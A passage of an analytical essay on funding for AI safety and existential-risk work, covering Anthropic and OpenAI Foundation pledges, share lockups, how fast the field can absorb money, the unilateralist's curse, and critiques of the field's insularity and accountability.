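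Neither promise, as announced, reserves anything for existential risk. Anthropic will keep its own safety research inside the company, and its main example of what the fund might do is helping workers harmed by AI. Global health and animal welfare charities also hope to receive money from the founders and employees.

The OpenAI Foundation has already begun to spend. It started 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a tax filing quoted by Slashdot. Its grants that year came to about $1 for every $4,000 of those assets, though it gained most of them only in October.

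By early December 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid several hundred million dollars of that, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost (*OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*). Much of this was for causes other than existential risk. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American non-profits that will share $50 million. The AI resilience programme is the closest to existential risk, but its planned $130 million would be about 13 percent of the $1 billion, and not all of it concerns existential risk. In September Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, joined the Foundation's board, which may lead the Foundation to spend more on the safety of AI models.

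| Source of money | Promised or held, for all causes | Paid so far | Reserved for existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112B at the offering price | No total announced | Nothing announced |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $56B at the offering price | No grants announced | Nothing announced |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167B in assets at the end of 2025 | About $41M in 2025 and several hundred million dollars in 2026 | Part of an AI resilience programme of more than $130M |

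### When Anthropic's staff can give

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and it says that roughly half take part in its donation-matching scheme. Olson reports that early employees got a three-to-one match, so a gift of $250,000 provides $1 million for charity. With the match included, many of these people will be mid-sized funders even though their own gifts are small.

Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the main release dates from the company's prospectus. The later batches in the table are not limited to staff.

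| Date | Shares that become free to sell | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | Up to 315 million, held by current and former staff and by directors other than founders | $26B |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million | $25B |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | $25B |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | $29B |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | $29B |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | $141B |

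More shares will unlock after each later earnings report. Even a completed donation may not reach a working charity for years, because many employees will use donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose charities later. Adam Nash, who runs a provider of these funds, expects AI workers to give quickly because they can already see AI's effects, though he has a business interest in their giving.

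### How fast can a field spend?

A field's absorptive capacity is how much more money it can spend before the quality of what it buys falls steeply. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the leading AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. If 5 percent of that went to AI safety, it would equal the $1.85 billion expected from all of the field's funders in 2026.

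Hiring is the first difficulty. If a worker costs $300,000 a year, including computing and overheads, another $1.85 billion would pay for about 6,200 people in a field that has between 2,000 and 3,000. If an experienced manager can supervise six people, the field would also need about 1,000 more managers, and employers already complain that they have too few. If the field started with 2,500 workers and grew by 40 percent a year, as it did between 2022 and 2025, it would take nearly four years to add 6,200 people.

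Choosing grants also takes staff time. Small-grant funds need more than 200 hours to give away $1 million, so distributing $1.85 billion in the same way would take about 200 people working full-time. Large funders will probably avoid this by making bigger grants. But few organisations can use $20 million well, and the Future of Humanity Institute left much of a smaller grant unspent.

Whether good proposals are scarce depends on how much money a funder has to give away. A few million dollars more would have paid for all the endorsed projects that grantmaking.ai could not fund, so a foundation that has to give away a billion would need to find many more.

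Past fortunes also suggest the money may not arrive quickly. Benjamin Soskis, the historian who studied the Nunn-Lugar programme, told the reporters that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, said that putting philanthropic money to use is hard and "not an automatic step".

Some purchases need fewer specialists. Buying a reusable protective mask for each of 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion at $30 a mask, and a small team could manage the order. Computing for AI safety research is another example, although somebody still has to design the experiments. How much new money a field can use well depends partly on whether it needs equipment or people. Biosecurity can probably absorb a sudden billion dollars better than AI alignment research can.

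### Do small donors now matter less?

When a much larger funder arrives, small gifts to ordinary AI-safety research probably do less good. If total funding rises from $1.85 billion to $5 billion and returns are logarithmic, a $20,000 gift will do only 37 percent as much good as before.

The opposite view is that small donors matter more because the new money comes from the industry that safety groups are supposed to watch. Reports on Claude from an evaluator funded mostly by Anthropic's shareholders would be as hard to trust as reports on OpenAI paid for by its Foundation. The older funders don't solve this problem, since they have ties to Anthropic too. Moskovitz was an early investor, though he and Tuna have moved their stake into a non-profit, and Jaan Tallinn led the company's first big funding round in 2021. Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares with more shares, so a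 charity or donor-advised fund that accepts them owns part of the company until it sells them.

Independence is expensive, however. A watchdog with a $5 million budget that wanted a third of it from unconnected small donors would need about 2,400 people giving $690 each. That is more donors than the Emerging Challenges Fund attracted in 2025, for just one organisation. Small donors' money would do the most good at a few groups that have to refuse industry money, such as those that test models or investigate the companies. There is little reason to spread it across the whole field for the sake of independence.

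Money unconnected to Anthropic will also remain useful for campaigns to pass AI laws. The Public Benefit Fund may not use any of its Anthropic equity for lobbying or political giving, though the company and its staff can still fund both in other ways.

A rich donor could also make an evaluator independent by giving it an endowment. A $100 million fund that paid out 4 percent a year would provide $4 million annually, and the donor could not take the money back after an unwelcome report. The donor would still have chosen which evaluator to endow, but the evaluator's staff would have less to fear than if they had to ask the same people for money every year.

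### Giving now or later

A donor who waits a year can invest the money and may learn something. Whether this is worthwhile depends on three things:

value of waiting a year = (1 + r) × (v₁ ÷ v₀) × (1 − d)

Here r is the return on the investment, v₀ and v₁ are the good a dollar does this year and next year, and d is the chance that the money will be useless by then, for example because the catastrophe has already happened. Waiting is better if the result is above 1.

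Suppose that in AI safety the return is 7 percent, total funding doubles so that each dollar does half as much good, and d is 5 percent. The result is 1.07 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.51, so a dollar given now does almost twice as much good as one held until next year. For nuclear work, with the same return, flat funding and a d of 1 percent, the result is 1.06, and waiting is slightly better. But a group that runs out of money while the donor waits may lose people it cannot hire back, and the formula includes that loss only if the donor lowers v₁.

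The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for waiting to give. He argues that most donors and governments are impatient, so a donor who cares equally about people in every century should often invest while others spend. Founders Pledge started a Patient Philanthropy Fund in 2021 to act on this idea. Waiting makes sense for a danger that will last for centuries, but much less sense for one that may be settled in ten years. Early donors can also pay to train the managers whom later donors will need, which helps the later donations achieve more.

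The coming AI money therefore gives small donors to AI safety a good reason to give before it arrives. That reason would disappear if the money didn't come. If the field's funding instead fell by half, each dollar would do twice as much good, and a donor who had kept some money in reserve could do a great deal with it.

### Holding the money in one stock

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $88.30 on 20 November, MarketWatch reported. By 4 December they were about 45 percent above the $83 offering price, according to Fortune. None of the founders had changed their plans, but over about two weeks the value of their pledge fell from about $150 billion to $119 billion and then rose to more than $160 billion.

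The finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder studied about 26,000 American stocks traded since 1926 and found that most returned less over their lifetimes than one-month government bills. Only 4 percent of companies accounted for all of the market's net gain. Anthropic may be one of the exceptions, but a charity should not rely on that to pay its staff.

AI-safety donors who hold AI shares also face a problem that other shareholders don't, because their money would disappear at the same time as other donors' money. Suppose the field's funding next year is equally likely to be $3 billion or $1 billion, depending on AI share prices. A dollar would then do three times as much good in the bad year as in the good one. A donor with $1 million in safe assets can give $1 million either way. A donor with AI stock can give $1.5 million in the good year and $500,000 in the bad one. Both give $1 million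 on average, but the second donor's gifts do 25 percent less good because most of the money arrives when it is least needed.

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran has set out an argument for the opposite strategy, often called mission hedging, in which a charity invests in the industry it opposes so that it has more money when the industry grows and does more harm. If AI share prices rise because AI is becoming more dangerous, the good year in the example may be when safety work is most urgent, and holding the stock could be right. It would be wrong if prices rose for some other reason, or if the danger came after a crash. Owning shares also gives a charity a financial reason to hope that regulators leave the company alone.

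Selling early has a cost too. Before it failed, FTX put $500 million into Anthropic. In 2024 its bankruptcy managers sold that stake for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers, and it would now be worth many times more. They were still right to sell, because they owed the customers money and could not know how the share price would change. A charity that receives $3 million in Anthropic stock to pay six researchers for three years is in much the same position.

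## Can small groups make things worse, and to whom do they answer?

FTX's founder was one of several early investors in Anthropic who said they worried about AI risk. People with the same worry also helped start DeepMind and OpenAI. This history is the hardest case for the view that small groups and donors have made the world safer. A grant that speeds up a dangerous technology puts everyone at risk, including people who never heard of it, whereas an ordinary failed grant loses only the donor's money.

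### Helping to start the AI companies

Around 2010, few investors took seriously the idea that a machine could match people at most tasks. DeepMind found its first investor when Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Peter Thiel. Jaan Tallinn also invested, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

Elon Musk did not want Google to control AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to him that people would almost certainly develop it regardless, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did so first. That December they and others announced OpenAI as a non-profit, with $1 billion in pledges. Campos and Schiff describe the $1 billion as a donation, but OpenAI said in 2024 that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

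In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected the partnership to matter more than the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part.

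Critics say that the groups and donors who feared an AI race started it. Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement before turning against it, makes the broadest version of this charge in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Torres argues that profit explains why Google and Microsoft put billions into AI, but that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew out of techno-utopian ideas, without which hardly anyone would be discussing human-level AI. That goes too far, since I. J. Good described such machines in 1965 and university researchers did much of the early work on neural networks. But Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up human-level AI, partly by helping DeepMind get funded. Altman had reason to tease Yudkowsky, one of his fiercest critics, but Yudkowsky did introduce DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel.

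The usual defence is that the companies would have found the money elsewhere. Campos and Schiff cite Moskovitz, who argued in 2023 that without the $30 million, OpenAI would only have raised funds a little earlier or from other people. The grant also gave Open Philanthropy a say in how OpenAI approached safety.

### What evidence could settle it?

OpenAI's finances partly support both sides. If donations totaled about $135 million, Open Philanthropy supplied roughly a fifth of them. Musk left the board and stopped giving while the grant was still running. OpenAI was short of money, so the grant probably mattered at the time. But in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, 33 times the size of the grant. A company that could attract that much would probably have survived a bad year in 2018, although it might have taken some months longer to reach its later results.

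Even a short delay could be worth a lot. Suppose 2,500 people are working on AI safety when dangerous AI arrives, and each costs $300,000 a year. The grant would have paid for 100 years of one person's work, which 2,500 people do in about 15 days. If the grant brought dangerous AI forward by more than 15 days, the field lost more working time than the money could have bought. This comparison is rough, because a year of work in 2017 may have been worth more than a year at the end, but it shows how much good the board seat had to do to make up for such a loss.

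The board seat gave less influence than it appeared to. Karnofsky gave it up in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. The directors had the legal power to remove a chief executive, but they could not keep him out when employees and investors with billions of dollars at stake opposed them.

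Anthropic's record is also mixed. By its own account, it had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. So a company with safety-minded founders did show restraint, but this delayed the race by a few months at most. Rival companies' planning documents would be better evidence. They might show that Google or OpenAI hurried a model out because of Anthropic, which would support the critics, or that they adopted safety tests because Anthropic had done so first, which would support the investors.

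Safety research can also speed up AI development. Christiano and others developed a way to train models on people's judgements of their answers, as a step towards making AI do what people want. The same method helped turn a clumsy text predictor into ChatGPT. Christiano has defended the work, arguing in part that others would soon have done it anyway. Some groups have acted on doubts about their own impact. Campos and Schiff report that Lightcone Infrastructure closed one of its main programmes because it could not tell whether the programme had done more good than harm.

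Campos and Schiff think many of these disputes are hard to resolve, because donors would need to know how the technology will develop and what a chief executive really intends. An environmental donor can at least measure carbon dioxide. Still, some of the three cases are less uncertain than others. The introduction to Thiel probably made the most difference, because few other investors were interested in 2010, and it cost nothing. By 2021 OpenAI had shown what large language models could do, so Anthropic's founders could have found other backers more easily.

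### The unilateralist's curse

Many people who worried about AI thought that starting another AI company was a bad idea, but their doubts made no difference because one group of founders and a few investors were enough to start one. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that when any member of a group can act without the others, as in this case, the group will take too many harmful actions even if every member is well-meaning and has no bias towards acting.

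If each of N people independently has a chance p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five funders each independently have a 10 percent chance of funding a harmful project, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 41 percent. With the thirteen funders that Manifund tracks, the chance would be 75 percent.

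The danger is greatest for projects that are only moderately harmful. Suppose funders' estimates of a project's value typically miss by one unit. If the project does one unit of harm, each funder has a 16 percent chance of thinking it good, and the chance that at least one of four funders does is about half. If it does three units of harm, the harm is so obvious that even with five funders there is almost no chance that any of them will fund it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a couple of dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but they destroyed large areas of farmland.

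Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their information before anyone acts, as David Relman's group did for almost three years before warning the public about mirror life. If they can't talk, each can ask what the others might know if they have all decided against the project, and demand a better case before going ahead. In one version of their model, the value of projects and the errors in judging them both vary by about one unit. A person acting alone should go ahead with any project whose estimated value is above zero. With two people, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

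People can also agree to follow a vote, a law or a shared rule even when they disagree with it. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

These remedies also block good, unusual ideas. Suppose five funders judge projects independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one but only a 30 percent chance of recognising a good, unusual one.

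| Rule | Harmful project gets funded | Good, strange project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| One supporter is enough | 41% | 83% |
| Two supporters needed | 8% | 47% |
| Majority needed | 1% | 16% |

If good and harmful projects are equally common, the number of supporters a project should need depends on how much damage a harmful one does. One should be enough if the harm is less than about 1.1 times the benefit of a good project. Two is best if the harm is between about 1.1 and 4 times the benefit, and a majority is best only above that. A fund for AI-safety students can therefore let one enthusiast decide, as the S-process does. For projects that might speed up AI or publish a recipe for a pathogen, requiring a second supporter would prevent most of the mistakes and still let through nearly half of the good ideas.

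Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that much progress has come from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most others with access to it would presumably have voted against leaking it. They reply that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and that in the past strong pressure to conform offset the unilateralist's curse. Scientists now win prizes for being original and first, so they may feel less of that pressure. That is plausible, but a junior researcher who depends on one funder may still be far too reluctant to disagree.

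The formula also assumes people make mistakes independently. If all five funders rely on the same adviser, the chance that at least one of them funds a harmful project falls from 41 percent to 10 percent. But when the adviser is wrong, all five are wrong, so a vote among them won't catch the mistake.

### How closely connected is AI safety?

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied AI safety as an epistemic community in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Ahmed says in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they began in 2022 by looking at whom the FTX Future Fund was paying. They then examined four ways the community develops and spreads its ideas. Princeton CITP, the technology-policy centre where they did the research, lists these as web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research,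 and prize competitions.

The four support one another. A student might read forecasts on a forum, enter a competition and then find a job through the 80,000 Hours website. Researchers post work on the forums without peer review, and others build on it within days. The study concludes that members now work throughout AI companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas keep reaching officials however much outsiders object. Some people join without accepting the whole outlook. Ahmed told Hendrix that computer scientists had taken Future Fund money to skip a term's teaching and treated it as just another grant, without asking about the funder's aims.

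The study is better evidence of how the community works than of how much it has changed policy, because Ahmed and her colleagues did not compare laws or budgets with what governments would have done otherwise. Ahmed also told Overthink that the community's think tanks and polling groups work much as such institutions always have. Her stronger complaint is that nobody asks the field's leading figures what the world could lose if they are wrong.

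*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured this insularity directly. It analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 to compare AI safety with AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased hiring software. About 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two fields. But ethics researchers were almost as insular as safety researchers, and people usually write papers with others who study the same subject. The study also left out forum posts and preprints, where much AI-safety work first appears.

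A lack of outside checking is more worrying than a lack of shared papers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attempt to break its main result, though nine properly discussed their limitations. Navaie did all the scoring alone, and the sample is so small that as many as 28 percent of alignment papers might have such checks. Even that would be low for a field whose results may help a company decide whether a model is safe to release.

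Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how personal the connections can be. METR, which began inside Christiano's research centre, has hired people from the AI companies whose models it tests and from Coefficient Giving. When Transformer published the article, Christiano led safety work at the American government's AI testing centre and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. He has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these conflicts in good faith. Transformer disclosed in the article that it gets most of its own money from Coefficient.

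Working with friends is fast. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that he has to vet strangers who apply to his team, but can take on people he already knows much more easily. Speed matters to people who expect dangerous AI within a few years, since even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. But members of a small group can also convince each other of something false. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on scheming AI with the claims of 50 years ago that apes had learned language. In both cases, a small circle of researchers had strong hopes or fears about what they would find.

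One funder also has a large influence on who joins the field. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that in a 2023 survey of 329 people, 60 percent listed a programme that one Open Philanthropy team was funding among the four main influences on their careers. The share across the whole field may be lower, because the funder chose whom to survey. But if the team has a blind spot, many of the people it helped to recruit may share it.

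### *Democratising Risk*

The best-known criticism of the wider field came from two researchers inside it, Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, who worked at a similar centre in Cambridge that Tallinn had co-founded. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that the study of existential risk rested on a "techno-utopian approach" that few people share. This approach combines the hope of improving on human biology, the view that people should maximise total happiness, and the belief that effects on the far future matter most.

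These values affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to develop advanced technology. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of peaceful, fair and sustainable life on Earth could therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt many people would agree. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers thought consequences alone make actions right or wrong, and fewer still would accept the full set of beliefs.

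Cremer and Kemp also worried that people who believe the whole future is at stake might justify extreme measures, such as mass surveillance. They wanted researchers to separate the study of extinction from any particular view of a good future, and to let citizens deliberate about which risks to accept. In a footnote, they traced much of the field's money to Musk, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and the founders of Open Philanthropy. In the 2024 book version, they added that the approach suits the interests of elites who are adding to existential risk.

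In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post about publishing the paper, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it and whether funders would turn against them and their institutes. She asked the effective altruism movement to break up its big funding bodies, explain its funding decisions, protect whistleblowers and pay for critical work. After FTX collapsed, *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows* expressed surprise at how little the movement had publicly discussed her proposals.

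Some defenders saw nothing wrong with a group specialising in a neglected problem because of its unusual values, since others were free to work on the problems they cared about. Defenders also argued that ordinary democracy is itself unfair to future people, who cannot vote. *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, linked from the podcast Critiques of EA (2023), responds to Cremer's proposals for sharing control of the money. If a movement tried to decide how Moskovitz spent his fortune, he could stop giving to it.

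The reply about ownership is legally correct, but accepting it means accepting that control of the field depends on a few rich people. The reply about specialising works well for some projects. Astronomers didn't need to share any philosophy with the public before they looked for asteroids, because almost everyone wants to avoid extinction. The reply works less well when a project puts others at risk, or when people would disagree about whether its goal is good. Building a safer superintelligence raises both problems.

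It is hard to establish whether the movement punishes critics. The paper came out, and in 2022 the movement ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of its own ideas. Other critics reply that people are afraid to publish the most damaging criticisms, so nobody can count them. Anonymous surveys of grantees would help if someone other than their funder ran them.

### Does anyone else do better?

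Tallinn and Moskovitz are unelected, as are the trustees of the MacArthur Foundation. A fair assessment compares how closely small groups are watched with how closely others who make such decisions are watched. The table shows the usual oversight in the United States.

| Who decides | Who can overrule or remove them | What they must publish | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A donor giving directly | Nobody, if the gift is legal | Nothing | Nobody else may know about the gift |
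| A small charity | Its board and, in practice, its main funder | A yearly tax return, usually without donors' names | The board, funder and staff may be friends |
| A large private foundation | Its own trustees, or the authorities if it breaks the law | A yearly tax return that lists its grants | No outsider can stop a legal but foolish grant |
| A listed company | Shareholders, regulators and courts | Audited accounts and major business risks | People at risk may own no shares |
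| An elected government | Voters, legislators and courts | Budgets and many records | Secrecy, and people abroad who cannot vote |

Large foundations are therefore not much more accountable than small funders, although they have to disclose more. The political philosopher Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that foundations answer to neither voters nor customers. He thinks a democracy can still have good reason to allow them, because they can try long-term experiments that politicians and companies would avoid. This is also the best defence of small donors who fund existential-risk work. It justifies experiments that the public can examine and reject, but not ones with irreversible effects.

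Companies have more formal checks, but these often fail to protect outsiders. OpenAI's directors removed its chief executive, but he was back in less than a week. A former employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff at OpenAI searched research papers for unflattering implications. Another former researcher said it was much easier to publish a claim about AI's benefits than one about its dangers. Even a small evaluator whose friendships create conflicts of interest may be more willing to publish bad news about a model than the company that made it.

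Governments are the most accountable of the five, but voters rarely hear about individual research grants. For example, public money was supporting early work towards mirror life before a small group raised the alarm and acted as a check on the large institutions.

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. Open Philanthropy told the public more about Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI than most foundations would have, but it still made the grant. Before funding work that might speed up a dangerous technology, a funder could pay two outside critics to argue against the grant and publish what they write. If that cost $20,000, it would have added less than 0.1% to the cost of the OpenAI grant, but it would be far too expensive for a $3,000 grant to a student.
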